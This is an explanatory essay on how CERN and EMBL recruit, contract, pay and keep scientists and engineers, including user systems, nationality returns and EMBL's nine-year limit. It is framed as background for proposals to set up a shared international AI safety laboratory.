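# How intergovernmental science organizations recruit and keep their staff: CERN, EMBL, JET and ITER

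## Who works at an international laboratory, and on what terms

An intergovernmental science organization is a body that states create by treaty, usually to build and run research equipment that no country wants to pay for alone. It has its own legal personality and staff rules, and its employees normally pay no national income tax on their salaries. Its member states fund it and vote in its council. People who propose a shared international laboratory for AI safety often point to such bodies as the model. How well the model fits depends a good deal on whether governments can bring leading scientists to one place and keep them there.

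The four organizations have staffed themselves in clearly different ways. CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, dates from 1954 and has 25 member states, which provided CHF 1,227.5 million of its CHF 1,438.3 million income in 2025. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), it had 2,575 staff (in full-time equivalents), 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 users, who are scientists working at the facility while employed and paid by a home university or institute. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), with headquarters in Heidelberg, began in 1974. Nearly thirty states fund it, and close to 2,000 people work there. The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in England, started in 1978 with several hundred people and about 80 per cent of its money from Euratom, the European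 Community's nuclear arm. ITER, a much larger fusion machine under construction in southern France, has had its own treaty organization since 2007. Its seven Members (China, Euratom, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States) contribute largely in equipment, and the central organization employs roughly a thousand people.

An international laboratory can hire excellent engineers but fail to attract leading researchers. Even if it recruits both, the governments that fund it may complain about how few of their nationals work there.

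### Four ways to staff a shared facility

A shared facility can employ people directly, take on young researchers for short fellowships, admit outside researchers as users, or borrow people on secondment, a temporary loan from a home employer that normally keeps the person's job open. In practice, these arrangements differ in who controls each stage of the person's career.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Where the next job comes from |
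|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct employment | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory's head | A longer contract there, or the open market |
| Fixed-term fellowship | The laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory's head, though most contracts simply run out | The open market |
| Visiting user | The home institute, within an agreed collaboration | The home institute | The home institute; the laboratory can only end the visit | The home institute |
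| Secondment | The home employer proposes, the laboratory accepts | Either side, or both | The home employer; the laboratory can only end the loan | The home employer |

The preamble to CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, September 2016 version) distinguishes the people CERN employs to build and operate its installations from the scientists it hosts, who use them. To judge whether CERN attracts leading experimental physicists, one should therefore look mostly at people who are not on its payroll.

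CERN advertises staff posts online, a board from the departments and the personnel office examines the applications, and the Director-General decides. Governments, acting through the Council, appoint only the Director-General and, on the Director-General's recommendation, the directors and department heads. Most recruits start on a limited-duration contract, which ends on a set date, and the 2016 text capped the total time on such contracts at eight years. A review can then lead to an indefinite contract, which has no end date. According to the preamble, limited-duration contracts let CERN adjust its numbers to the phases of a project and give more young people experience, while indefinite contracts keep people who know the machines on projects that take decades. In 2025, 35 per cent of the staff held limited-duration contracts. The Director-General can dismiss a staff member during a twelve-month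 probation period, and later for poor work or misconduct. If the Council cuts posts, the Director-General must establish that no other post in the organization would suit a staff member before dismissing them.

CERN fellows are graduates who come to continue their professional development. Specialist committees recommend them, CERN pays them a stipend, and the 2016 rules allowed them to stay for at most three years. These short stays give the laboratory a steady flow of recently trained people, while fellows gain experience but soon have to look for work again. EMBL also limits how long senior scientists can stay, and their posts end after nine years.

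A user comes under an agreement between CERN and the home institution. If the user loses the job at home, or the home institution withdraws its consent, the association with CERN ends as well. The first contract could run for three years and each renewal for five, so "visitor" can be a misleading word. CERN's *Human resources* page announces that the laboratory will now process cost-of-living allowances for such people, on behalf of third parties, for up to 11 years. The longer limit should help the experiments to keep a stable presence on site during the accelerator's long shutdown. (The contract lengths for staff, fellows and users all date from 2016. A modification of July 2026 to CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2026) replaced the pages that contain them.)

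Staff on secondment work inside the project team and take daily direction from the project, but they depend on their home employer for promotion, pension and their next post. This removes most of the risk of going for a scientist with a permanent job at home, but the laboratory gets only the people the home employer is willing to spare. CERN makes little use of secondment. Its nearest equivalent is the scientific associate, whom it invites individually with the home institution's consent, and it had 38 of them at the end of 2025. JET relied on staff on loan for most of its team. ITER has a related category, ITER Project Associates, who work at ITER under an agreement with a home institute and remain that institute's employees.

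### Law, appeals and tax

A CERN engineer cannot sue the laboratory in a Swiss or French employment court. States grant international organizations immunity from national courts so that they can function independently, as CERN (2025) explained in a seminar on its internal justice system. Staff rules, internal circulars and the employment contract take the place of national labour law.

In *The international civil service*, the legal scholar Tavadian (2024) argues that states and international officials owe duties to the organization but not directly to each other. The official owes loyalty to the employer alone, and a government that wants something from an official has to go through the employer. Officials' immunities also belong to the organization, which can waive them. In a 1955 judgment concerning an official named Leff, a tribunal explained why. If any of seventy-two member states could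 accuse one of its own citizens on the staff of disloyalty and oblige the director to assist the inquiry, every international official would work in uncertainty and insecurity.

CERN's employees may not take instructions from a government or any other outside authority. This rule does not cover users, who still answer to their universities and institutes. Most of the people who do research at CERN are users, so they lack the independence that the law of international organizations protects. This has worked well enough at CERN, where research is open, but it might cause more trouble at a laboratory that does secret work.

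Because the organization has legal immunity, it has a duty to provide some other judge for staff disputes. Under the 2016 rules, a CERN employee who objected to a decision had 60 days to lodge an internal appeal, which went to a board of three staff members. The Director-General named one member, another came from the Staff Association, and those two chose the third. The board gave an opinion, but CERN's own Director-General made the final decision. According to the CERN Staff Association's *ECHO*, a lawyer from outside CERN has chaired the board since the summer of 2026, alongside two CERN colleagues.

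After that the employee can go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which also hears cases from EMBL and ITER. USF's *ILO Tribunal*, an article by a federation of staff unions on whether the tribunal still deserves trust, notes that the tribunal's statute formally limits the judges to applying the terms of appointment and service conditions of the organization concerned. The employer therefore writes most of the rules that the judges apply when an employee sues it.

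CERN salaries are exempt from national income tax, but CERN deducts an internal tax from them at source. If a member state taxes the salaries anyway, CERN refunds the employee. In 2025 the internal tax came to CHF 38.1 million, which CERN recorded as both revenue and an expense. The arrangement stops a host country from collecting income tax on wages that other countries have paid for. It also means that people in the same job take home the same salary whatever their nationality.

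### What the pay should be

Two principles govern salaries, as Evrard (2025) explained in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, a seminar for the CERN Staff Association. Under the Noblemaire principle, named after the chairman of a League of Nations committee, internationally recruited professional staff should be paid enough to attract nationals of every member state, including the one with the highest salaries. Under the Flemming principle, conditions for support staff should be among the best that local employers offer.

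CERN compares its salaries with those of other employers every five years. For grades 1 to 3, it surveys employers in the Geneva region. For grades 4 to 10, the OECD collects figures from employers in the member states with the most competitive salaries. The Director-General uses the results to make a proposal to the Council, which decides. The Council may take the budget into account, so it can décline to close a gap between CERN's salaries and those of other employers.

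The rule of equal pay for equal work also limits how a laboratory can respond to a shortage of recruits from one country. Even if German industry pays more, the laboratory cannot pay a German engineer more than a Portuguese colleague in the same post. To offer Germans more, it has to raise the whole pay scale, which is expensive, and member states with lower wages have little reason to vote for the increase.

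### Counting nationals

Governments that pay for a laboratory usually want to see their own people in it. The standard measure is the personnel return:

personnel return = country's share of the staff ÷ country's share of the budget

A return of 1 means that a country's share of staff posts equals its share of the budget. By Evrard's figures, Germany pays about 20 per cent of CERN's budget and Germans hold about 6 per cent of the staff posts, so Germany's return is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. CERN had about 2,536 staff in 2024, so 6 per cent is roughly 150 people. A return of 1 would mean a little over 500 Germans.

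A country's return ratio changes slowly because each year's recruits are few compared with existing staff. If all 218 staff members CERN hired in 2025 had been German, and no Germans had left, Germany's ratio would have risen only to about 0.7. The ratio is also crude, because it counts a technician the same as a head of department and leaves out users, so a country whose universities send hundreds of physicists gets no credit for them. Host countries tend to have high ratios (France's was 2.72 in 2024), presumably in part because support staff live nearby.

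Organizations can respond to a low return in several ways, and people tend to call all of them quotas. Strictly, a nationality quota is a binding number or share of posts that only one country's nationals may fill. If no suitable national applies, the post stays empty or goes to a weaker candidate from that country.

A target range is looser. Bouayad-Agha and Hernández (1996), in *Comparison of Methods of Calculating Equitable Geographical Distribution*, described the system at the United Nations, where each state had a midpoint with a margin of 15 per cent on either side:

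midpoint = B × (0.40 ÷ N + 0.55 × c + 0.05 × p)

B is the number of posts the system covers, N the number of member states, c the state's share of the budget and p its share of the population of all member states. With 2,550 posts and 185 members, a state with 1 per cent of both the budget and the population had a midpoint of about 21 and a range of roughly 18 to 24. On contributions alone, it would have been entitled to 25 or 26. Dividing 40 per cent of the posts equally among member states shifts posts from large contributors to small ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave all the weight to contributions, which amounts to aiming for a personnel return of 1 for every state.

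The inspectors Bouayad-Agha and Hernández also call these figures quotas, but nobody had to meet them. Geographical distribution applied to fewer than 20 per cent of occupied posts across the UN organizations, and the inspectors found no evidence that appeals from governing bodies generally did much to correct imbalances.

Under CERN's staff rules, the Director-General must strive for "as fair a distribution as possible" of nationalities, but only among people of the highest competence. Under the hiring policy that CERN launched in 2024, as Evrard describes it, the shortlist for a post should include candidates from under-represented states, and at most half of those invited to interview may come from over-represented ones. CERN presents this as neither a quota nor a hiring restriction, which is true of the final choice, since the board may choose anyone on the shortlist. But the limit does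 restrict who is interviewed, and a strong French or Italian applicant could miss out because of it.

### Evidence of staff quality

The quality of recruits is harder to establish than where they come from. The most accessible indicator is the number of applications per post. In 2025 CERN published 213 vacancies and drew 21,255 applicants, about 100 for each. The ratio fell from about 155 in 2020 to 82 in 2022, but a loss of appeal is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because applications also depend on the wider job market, the kinds of post on offer and the ease of applying. Above all, the ratio leaves out people who decided not to apply because of the salary.

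Refused offers would be better evidence, since they involve people the laboratory wanted to hire. But CERN's yearly staffing table does not include them, and a selection board that expects a candidate to refuse may not make an offer.

Resignation counts can also mislead. They leave out people whose limited-duration contracts run out, even if the laboratory wanted to keep them, and a low count can mean that staff would struggle to find work elsewhere. Evrard reports a CERN personnel survey in which one complaint was that jobs are so specialised that it is difficult to move to industry afterwards. Fellowships and nine-year posts are meant to end in departure, so later careers are a reasonable test of them. But those careers take a decade to observe, and a former fellow who becomes a professor might have become one anyway.

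Users produce most of the scientific output at a user facility. The number of papers submitted each year also depends on timing. ATLAS, one of CERN's two largest experiments, submitted 127 papers in 2024 and 74 in 2025, although the accelerator ran just as well in both years.

The closest thing to a direct test of how good the engineers and technicians are is whether the machine gets built and works. In 2025 CERN's main collider delivered more collisions than its revised target. But others share the credit and the blame for such results. The collider's upgrade depends partly on in-kind contributions, which are equipment that partners supply in place of money, and CERN reported that magnets from Japan and crab cavities from the United States were late. Crab cavities deflect the beams so that more particles collide. CERN could not have prevented those delays by hiring differently. At ITER,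 the Members supply most of the machine in kind, so it is even harder to judge the quality of the central staff by the schedule.

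## CERN from 1954: a small permanent staff and thousands of visiting scientists

In the late 1940s European physicists were falling behind the Americans for lack of equipment. Particle accelerators drive particles to very high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions. No European country was willing to pay alone for one that could compete with the new American machines. In a 2004 interview that CERN has republished, the French diplomat François de Rose recalled the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer telling him that European countries should pool their money, because it would be unhealthy if their scientists had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do fundamental research.

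De Rose toured the European capitals in 1949 with the physicist Francis Perrin and found little interest. Scientists feared that an international centre would take money from their own laboratories, and officials associated "atomic research" with bombs. The breakthrough came in June 1950, when the American physicist Isidor Rabi persuaded a UNESCO conference in Florence to back regional research centres. As the historian John Krige explained in Physics Today (2004), Europeans took this as a sign that the American government would not oppose them. Rabi's model was Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which nine universities had set up together, but in Europe governments would take the place of the universities.

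It is less clear than CERN now suggests how much the loss of physicists to America mattered to its founders. CERN's *Where did it all begin?* gives two founding aims, to stop the brain drain and to help unite post-war Europe, and Krige also lists the brain drain among the founders' concerns. But Kowarski, who had directed one of the planning groups, gave a different explanation in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). He remembered scientists looking for a way to get large equipment and politicians looking for something that European countries could do together. The physicist Louis de Broglie did not mention emigration in the 1949 message to a Lausanne conference in which he proposed a European laboratory. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) does not list it among the organization's purposes either, although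 these do include the interchange and training of scientists.

CERN's founders probably wanted, among other things, to keep physicists in Europe, and they expected to do so by building a particle accelerator. Without counts of how many physicists left before and after 1954, we cannot tell how well this worked. CERN brought its first Director-General, the Nobel laureate Felix Bloch, back to Europe from Stanford, but he returned to Stanford in 1955.

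The planners had less trouble recruiting people to build the accelerators. By September 1954, when the convention came into force, CERN had a staff of 120, nearly half of them working on the larger of two planned machines. Some had given up secure jobs at home before the organization legally existed, with only a moral commitment that it would employ them. Kowarski attributed this largely to the size of the project. The accelerator group had been asked to explore how to build the biggest machine in the world, and he thought this appealed to active minds far more than the general good of European physics would have.

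### Visitors take over the experiments

CERN's founders always meant it to be open to outside physicists, but today's user system came later. The convention mentions people outside the staff only in passing, to put them under the Director-General's authority while they work at the laboratory. When CERN's larger accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, was nearly ready in 1959, the management asked physicists across Europe to propose experiments, but few had ideas and even fewer had equipment.

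CERN's own staff therefore did most of the early experiments. Krige's *The relationship between CERN and its visitors in the 1970s* (1990) traces how this changed among teams that used electronic detectors at the Proton Synchrotron. In 1961, five of the six teams consisted of CERN staff with an occasional visitor. By 1965 only three of twelve did, and in 1969 three of 22. Of the other 19, ten mixed CERN staff with outsiders and nine had no CERN members. Meanwhile, the larger member states had built their own accelerators, and their universities had trained a generation of physicists on them.

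Electronic detectors also kept visitors in Geneva longer. Until the mid-1960s many physicists worked with bubble chambers, tanks of liquid in which particles leave visible trails. Cameras recorded the trails, and physicists could take the film home to study. Electronic detectors needed adjusting throughout a run, so physicists had to be on site, sometimes for months. In 1966 about 600 European physicists worked with each technique, but by 1970 986 worked with electronic detectors and 708 with bubble chambers.

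In 1971, the member states agreed to build a much more powerful accelerator at Geneva, the Super Proton Synchrotron, which would leave most national machines out of date. Britain closed its two national accelerators in 1977 and 1978. Physicists who had treated CERN as one facility among several now depended on it, and many resented being guests there.

The division of labour that developed in these years has lasted. CERN gave visiting teams beams, magnets and engineering help free of charge, while their home institutes normally paid for detectors, electronics, technicians, computing and salaries. Around the end of 1974, CERN employed only 77 experimental and 19 theoretical physicists, compared with 353 engineers and 197 applied physicists. For 2019, CERN (2020) counted 83 research physicists on a staff of 2,660, and nearly all the others worked in design, construction, operations or administration.

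### How a physicist joins an experiment

A physicist at an American university can work on ATLAS only if the university belongs to the ATLAS collaboration, the group of institutes that builds and operates the detector. CERN's General Conditions for experiments set organizational and financial rules for collaborations and their member institutes. Within a collaboration, people belong to teams, each representing one institute on one experiment (CERN, 2021). The institute appoints the team leader. According to CERN's *FAQ Team Leaders Responsibilities/Administrative responsibilities*, the institute's director may take the role but cannot also sign the appointment.

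The university then signs a Home Institution Declaration for the physicist. It also takes on continuing duties that CERN (2026) sets out for all home institutes, such as making sure that its people have enough training and are medically fit for their work at CERN.

Next, the team leader opens an online registration. CERN's *EDH Pre-Registration form* records the physicist's position at their home institution, the expected length of the association and the average share of time at CERN. The Users Office checks the papers, and the physicist signs a contract of association there in person. Colleagues who do not come to CERN can register as external participants, which gives them a computing account and remote access to the experiment's data but does not allow them to enter the site.

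CERN does not interview the physicist or compare them with other candidates. It relies on the university to have hired a competent person and on the team leader to have chosen a suitable one. This saves CERN a great deal of work, and makes the quality of the researchers there depend on hundreds of universities.

CERN has more control over which experiments run. According to Krige, proposals for beam time in 1973 went first to the committee for the relevant accelerator, which usually discussed them at a meeting open to any interested physicist. A smaller group examined the technical needs in private. A research committee under the Director-General then gave its approval. Outside physicists chaired the accelerator committees, but the research committee had 15 members from CERN and seven from outside.

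Conversations beforehand mattered more than the formal votes. Wolfgang Paul, one of the senior physicists at CERN, said in 1969 that many proposals never reached a committee because physicists dropped them after talking to him or two colleagues. This helps explain why CERN later refused only about 20 per cent of proposals, compared with 30 per cent at SLAC, Stanford's accelerator laboratory. A 1980 review of the procedure found some unease among physicists but no serious complaints.

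The experiments largely decide how physicists are credited. The team leader marks on the registration form whether a physicist counts as an author, following the experiment's authorship policy. On ALICE, another of the large detectors, the form also records whether someone counts towards the maintenance and operation budget, so an institute that lists more senior people presumably has to pay more. The big collaborations sign their papers jointly, so a university that wants to judge one member's work has to ask colleagues what that person did.

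### Where the users come from

At the end of 2024 CERN had 12,406 users. CERN (2025) grouped them by the location of their home institute, which is often outside their country of nationality.

| Location of home institute | Users | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 7,704 | 62% |
| United States | 2,101 | 17% |
| Associate member states | 602 | 5% |
| China | 472 | 4% |
| Japan | 229 | 2% |
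| Elsewhere | 1,298 | 10% |

CERN had about 2,536 staff that year and nearly five users for every employee. The ratio of users to staff on site on a given day is lower, because many users spend only part of the year in Geneva.

The United States is an observer and has never been a member, but its institutes have more users at CERN than those of any member state. Italy is second with 1,657, followed by Germany with 1,260 and the United Kingdom with 1,029. The number of American users has grown since 2014, when the physicist Quigg reported 1,765 scientists at 112 institutes.

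These Americans come although their government has no vote in the Council. They don't need that vote, because their careers are at home. A treaty organization can evidently attract large numbers of scientists from a country that never signed the treaty. But the figures don't show how many of them would resign from a university post to take a job at CERN.

Member states also lose little by letting outsiders in, because CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. The American government saw advantages in this openness from the beginning. According to Krige's 2004 article, a laboratory where European physicists could talk freely about unclassified work also made it easy for Americans to find out what others were doing.

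CERN's openness costs money, and member states provide most of the money for the accelerators. The United States contributes equipment and its institutes pay their own people, but CERN could not run on these contributions alone. By the 1980s, one of the largest member states had begun to question whether its subscription was good value.

### The review that Britain prompted

In 1985 a British committee under the biochemist John Kendrew recommended cutting CERN's budget by a quarter. The British government then pressed for an international review of the laboratory, and the Council set one up in 1986 under the French physicist Anatole Abragam. Its seven members, none of them from CERN's staff, included executives from Olivetti and Norsk Hydro, a management consultant and a former Spanish finance minister.

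The committee presented interim findings in June 1987. According to Turney's *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings*, the committee's most urgent advice was to freeze long-term appointments and cut the staff of 3,500 by 500 within two years. The committee wrote that CERN's static and ageing workforce would otherwise leave it "doomed to paralysis of an all-too-familiar kind".

According to Physics Today's *Abragam and Rubbia reports chart future for CERN* (1987), the average CERN employee was 45.5 years old in July 1986. Only 402 people left in the five years to the end of 1985, or about 2.3 per cent of the staff a year. Of these, 65 resigned voluntarily and 189 left with a special payment. Krige found that 91 per cent of the staff had indefinite contracts by 1987, up from about 60 per cent at the end of 1971.

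In 1973 the European Committee for Future Accelerators, which represents particle physicists in the member states, set up a working group on relations between CERN and its visitors. Many of its members wanted CERN to stop adding permanent posts for physicists. They argued that every permanent post kept out people who might otherwise have spent a few years at CERN, and that staff with a job for life had little reason to keep up contacts elsewhere. CERN replied that large pieces of apparatus took five years or more to build and needed people who would stay with them. It added that employers in the member states were offering more and more job security, and that good candidates would not come to Geneva for less security.

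Both arguments have some merit, but CERN's is stronger for engineers than for research physicists, most of whom already came and went as visitors. The weakness of CERN's position was that indefinite contracts had become normal for almost everyone.

Herwig Schopper, the Director-General, told Physics Today that his reaction to the interim report was "quite positive" and that a staff cut of 10 to 15 per cent might be possible in the long run. That meant 350 to 525 of CERN's 3,500 staff, so he and the committee disagreed mainly about how fast to cut. He also noticed a tension between cutting staff and improving technical support. Users had complained to the committee that this support had gone from good or superb to poor since CERN began building the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), a new accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel, though Schopper said that the complaints came mostly from users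 with no interest in LEP.

Wolfgang Kummer, the Council's president, thought that CERN could manage both if it reassigned staff again. It had already moved 1,000 of its 3,500 staff to building LEP without expanding its workforce. This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction of paralysis. Staff who never leave an organization can still change jobs within it, and the appeal of a new machine seems to have made this easier at CERN.

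The British government had wanted savings, but Abragam stressed that CERN would have to spend money on severance pay and retraining before it could save any. The committee also declined to recommend a lower budget. It argued that a cut decided in advance would endanger the laboratory without helping its managers decide what to change.

The Council followed much of the advice, but more slowly. In June 1988 it offered early retirement, hoping that about 200 people would leave, and CERN approved 230 departures, Physics Today reported the following January. The Council planned to reduce the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996 while recruiting at least 50 people a year. This cut was somewhat larger than the committee's 500 and spread over about eight years instead of two. The Council rejected a proposal to move new technical and support staff onto Swiss and French social security. CERN's management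 had strongly opposed the change, which would have created two classes of employee. CERN also reconstituted its users' advisory committee, with members to be nominated by physics organizations in each country. In December 1988 Britain announced that it would stay. It had also won a new formula for contributions that would reduce its own from 1990.

The staff shrank to 2,531 by 2015, and indefinite contracts became less common, covering 65 per cent of staff in 2025. Yet the average age in 2019 was 45.4, almost the same as in 1986. Staff on limited-duration contracts averaged about 37 years old, and those on indefinite contracts about 50. The reforms gave more young people a few years at CERN, but most of its permanent employees are still middle-aged.

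### The user system or the machine

The user system lets physicists work at CERN without giving up a university career, and it gives CERN the help of thousands of people it could never afford to employ. This may explain CERN's scientific standing, but another possible explanation is that physicists come for an accelerator they cannot find anywhere else and would accept almost any arrangement to use it.

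The history of the 1970s suggests that CERN's accelerators attracted visitors despite the financial and practical difficulties of working there. A working group found in 1976 that CERN paid its staff two to four times what physicists in equivalent jobs earned in the member states. Even with allowances for living in Geneva, visitors had less to spend than CERN staff doing the same work in the same team. Those with teaching duties had to divide their time between CERN and their universities. One married lecturer at Manchester wrote that he saw no way to go on contributing to this kind of research once Britain had closed its accelerator at Daresbury. Still, the number of users on site grew rapidly, with particularly sharp rises around 1969 and 1975, when physicists were preparing experiments for new accelerators.

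Brookhaven and SLAC also had user systems that took proposals from outside physicists, and Krige notes that American visitors made some of the same complaints about their host laboratories. Since CERN shared this arrangement with its competitors, it can hardly explain why CERN overtook them.

The cancellation of a rival American collider probably did more to bring American physicists to CERN than convenient registration did. In 1987 American physicists were planning the Superconducting Super Collider, with nearly three times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) that CERN hoped to build. The Abragam committee thought that CERN should probably drop the LHC if the Americans built theirs soon. The United States cancelled its project in 1993, CERN went ahead, and American physicists who wanted to work at the highest energies had to go to Geneva. Far fewer would probably have come if both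 machines had been built. The committee attributed the enthusiasm it found at CERN to the laboratory's world leadership, and warned that CERN would lose its attraction if it lost that lead.

In 1959 the Proton Synchrotron was among the most powerful accelerators in the world, but European physicists were slow to use it because they lacked the experience and equipment. Over the next ten years national laboratories and universities supplied both. In 1973 the national laboratories together employed about 4,500 people and spent some 500 million Swiss francs a year, compared with 3,500 people and 570 million at CERN. The user system gave CERN access to the national laboratories' resources. By then, according to a senior CERN physicist, no CERN group in the division that used electronic detectors was strong enough to do an experiment on its own.

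CERN's employees have also done more than serve visiting scientists. During Schopper's eight years as Director-General, staff scientists won three Nobel Prizes. The laboratory needed some outstanding people of its own, even though most of the physicists who used it were employed by other institutions.

On balance, physicists want to come to CERN because of the accelerator, and the user system makes it possible for so many of them to do so. A laboratory that copied CERN's contracts of association but had no equipment that scientists lacked at home would probably attract few leading researchers. A laboratory that had such equipment but employed all its users would attract more, but it would lose those unwilling to leave a university post and would have to pay the rest itself.

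## EMBL from 1974: research posts that end after nine years

CERN could leave most of its research to visitors, who had to come to Geneva to use the accelerator. Molecular biologists could do much of their work in an ordinary university laboratory, so EMBL had to employ its own researchers and give them a reason to come. It mostly hired people near the start of their careers, gave each a research group to run, and expected them to leave within nine years.

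The idea for EMBL came out of a 1962 meeting at CERN, according to a fortieth-anniversary magazine from 2014 that EMBL (2023) has put online. The physicists Leo Szilard and Viktor Weisskopf lamented how many European scientists had left for America after the war. Szilard suggested copying CERN for molecular biology, and the two won over the biologists James Watson and John Kendrew. Kendrew, who later chaired the British committee on CERN, did much of the organizing and became EMBL's first Director-General.

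National ministers worried that a central laboratory would take their best scientists. In theory, compulsory turnover eases that worry, because a country that loses a biologist at 33 can hope to get a more experienced one back at 42. But it is not clear that the founders ever made this argument to ministers. In the magazine's history of the period, the former EMBL writer David States gives more weight to equipment that national laboratories would have struggled to support. The biophysicist Kenneth Holmes proposed studying biological structures with X-rays from a physics accelerator in Hamburg, and his first results, in 1970, helped make the case.

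The treaty that ten states signed in 1973, the *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), leaves contract terms to the staff rules and does not mention a nine-year limit. The Council adopts those rules by a two-thirds majority of all member states. The treaty was at first to run for seven years, and the Council could decide to let it end then, so the early management could hardly have promised anyone a job for life.

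Kendrew looked for talented people at the beginning of their careers, and many of those he hired had just spent a few years in American laboratories. His successor Lennart Philipson, who took over in 1982, turned the practice of moving people on into formal rules for group leaders and other staff, and seems to have been the first to make departure a written requirement. States gives two reasons for the policy: newcomers would bring fresh approaches, and those who left would take what they had learned back to the member states.

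### How a group leader arrives and leaves

A group leader at EMBL runs an independent research team, usually for the first time. According to EMBL's *Group leader recruitment*, candidates need a doctorate but no set amount of experience after it, and past recruits had spent one to seven years as postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after the PhD). Candidates present their work and plans to a search committee. EMBL's senior scientists and the Scientific Advisory Committee must then endorse the search committee's choice.

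The first contract lasts five years, including six months of probation. It can be extended to at most nine years in total, subject to a favourable review by the Scientific Advisory Committee. Under the treaty, the Council appoints the committee's members as individual scientists rather than as representatives of their countries. The Director-General proposes the names after consulting the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an academy of biologists. Governments therefore have a say in who reviews a group leader but do not conduct the review.

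EMBL expects most people to pass the external review. EMBL's *Group Leader* (2019), an advertisement for a post in Heidelberg, offered a first contract of five years and said that the laboratory foresaw an extension to nine, subject to the review. *Group Leader Molecular Mechanisms of Environmental Adaptation*, an EMBL advertisement for a post in Rome with interviews in March 2026, also offered five years, renewable.

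A good review gives an EMBL group leader four more years, but even the best must leave after nine years in total. An assistant professor on the tenure track at an American university also faces a review after several years, but one who passes gets a permanent job.

The nine-year rule has exceptions, though. Ewan Birney, who led the laboratory for a time in early 2026, says the rule limits most of EMBL's scientists. The anniversary magazine lists Gareth Griffiths as a group leader from 1977 to 2009, and Matthias Hentze, a director when the magazine appeared, had been at EMBL since 1989.

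Long stays like these may have been fairly common. In its programme for 2017 to 2021, EMBL (2020) reported that 25 per cent of its faculty had turned over in five years. If every post ended after exactly nine years, the figure would be 5 ÷ 9, or about 56 per cent, and higher if some people left early. Turnover would be 25 per cent if about 45 per cent of the faculty left after nine years and the rest stayed. Rapid growth could also lower the figure, because recent recruits are not yet due to leave, and so could a broad definition of faculty. Still, EMBL probably kept more of its senior scientists than the name "nine-year rule" suggests.

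### What EMBL offers in return

EMBL pays for the group leader's post, a technician or equivalent, an average of two PhD students and a year of a postdoc's salary. This supports a group of four or five people without any outside grant. EMBL also provides a separate budget for materials, travel and equipment, and does not charge the group for overheads. New university lecturers often have to win a grant before they can hire anyone, so a biologist with an ambitious plan and no track record as a leader can start much faster in Heidelberg.

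Group leaders also have little teaching to do, as EMBL (2017) pointed out in another recruitment notice. Their pay seems good for scientists of their age. The 2019 post was at grade 9, and EMBL more recently advertised a human resources post at that grade for at least €6,852 a month after tax.

Because most groups are small and junior, EMBL provides many services centrally. Its core facilities cover electron microscopy, genomics, protein analysis and several other techniques, and groups usually pay only for the materials they use. Group leaders therefore do not have to spend two of their nine years setting up a microscope, and the microscope and its operators can stay when the group leaves.

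EMBL also receives outside grants, which made up about 20 per cent of its income when it wrote its recruitment page and brought in more than €40 million in 2013. The core funding still matters most to a newcomer, because it doesn't depend on winning a competition in the first year.

EMBL sets no nationality restriction for group leaders, and its treaty contains neither a quota nor a clause like CERN's on the fair distribution of nationalities. The Director-General appoints the staff, with the Council's approval for senior posts. Turnover may have made the lack of a quota easier for governments to accept. If a state has few nationals at EMBL today, its scientists can compete for posts there in a few years, whereas an indefinite contract at CERN may fill a post for decades.

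### What became of the trainees

The best evidence on careers after EMBL concerns people who trained there. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, published in the journal eLife, covers 2,284 people who finished a PhD or left a postdoc at the laboratory between 1997 and 2020. The researchers started from EMBL's records and looked each person up on Google, first in 2017 and again in 2021. They found the current job of 89 per cent and reconstructed a detailed career history for 71 per cent.

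| Position in 2021 | PhD alumni (969) | Former postdocs (1,315) | All (2,284) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | 22.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Other academic research, service or teaching | 10.5% | 21.4% | 16.8% |
| Academic postdoc | 17.3% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Research in industry | 15.8% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Science-related work outside research | 18.4% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Work unrelated to science | 4.9% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
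| Unknown | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The first three rows together show that 55 per cent were in academic research, service or teaching. A principal investigator leads a research team with scientific and financial independence, and 636 of the 2,284 had reached that position.

Later trainees were less likely to become principal investigators. Of those who received their PhDs between 2000 and 2005, 37 per cent were principal investigators in 2018, compared with 11 per cent of those who finished between 2011 and 2015. Most of this gap is to be expected, because the later group had had far less time, but later cohorts were still less likely to have become principal investigators when the researchers compared people at the same number of years after EMBL. Among PhD alumni who became principal investigators within nine years, the average wait also rose, from 5.2 years for those who finished in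 1997–2004 to 6.1 years for those who finished in 2005–2012.

This probably happened because universities everywhere trained more biologists without creating enough permanent posts for them, not because of anything EMBL did. Stanford's biology graduates showed almost the same trend, with 34 per cent of the earlier group in research faculty posts and 13 per cent of the later one. Figures from Toronto and three other universities were similar.

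The study covers trainees, not group leaders. Its comparison with Stanford suggests that EMBL's PhD graduates did about as well as Stanford's, but without a control group, nobody knows how the same people would have done if they had trained elsewhere. The study also doesn't test the nine-year rule, because PhD students would leave after about four years under any system.

The researchers also found that a group leader's seniority did not help to predict which trainees became principal investigators. This minor result bears on the nine-year rule because a laboratory that keeps replacing its group leaders gives many students an inexperienced supervisor. A trainee's own publications were a much better predictor. Former postdocs with one first-author paper from EMBL were 3.2 times as likely to become principal investigators as those with none.

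### What became of the group leaders

The evidence for group leaders is much thinner. In a summary of its 2017–2021 programme, EMBL (2020) reported that 30 per cent of them held awards from the European Research Council (ERC). The ERC gives large grants to individual researchers in an open competition, so this is a sign of quality, though it would be easier to judge with a similar figure for comparable institutes. The awards do not show whether EMBL made these people better scientists or picked good ones, but picking good ones would be enough to show that a treaty organization can attract strong researchers.

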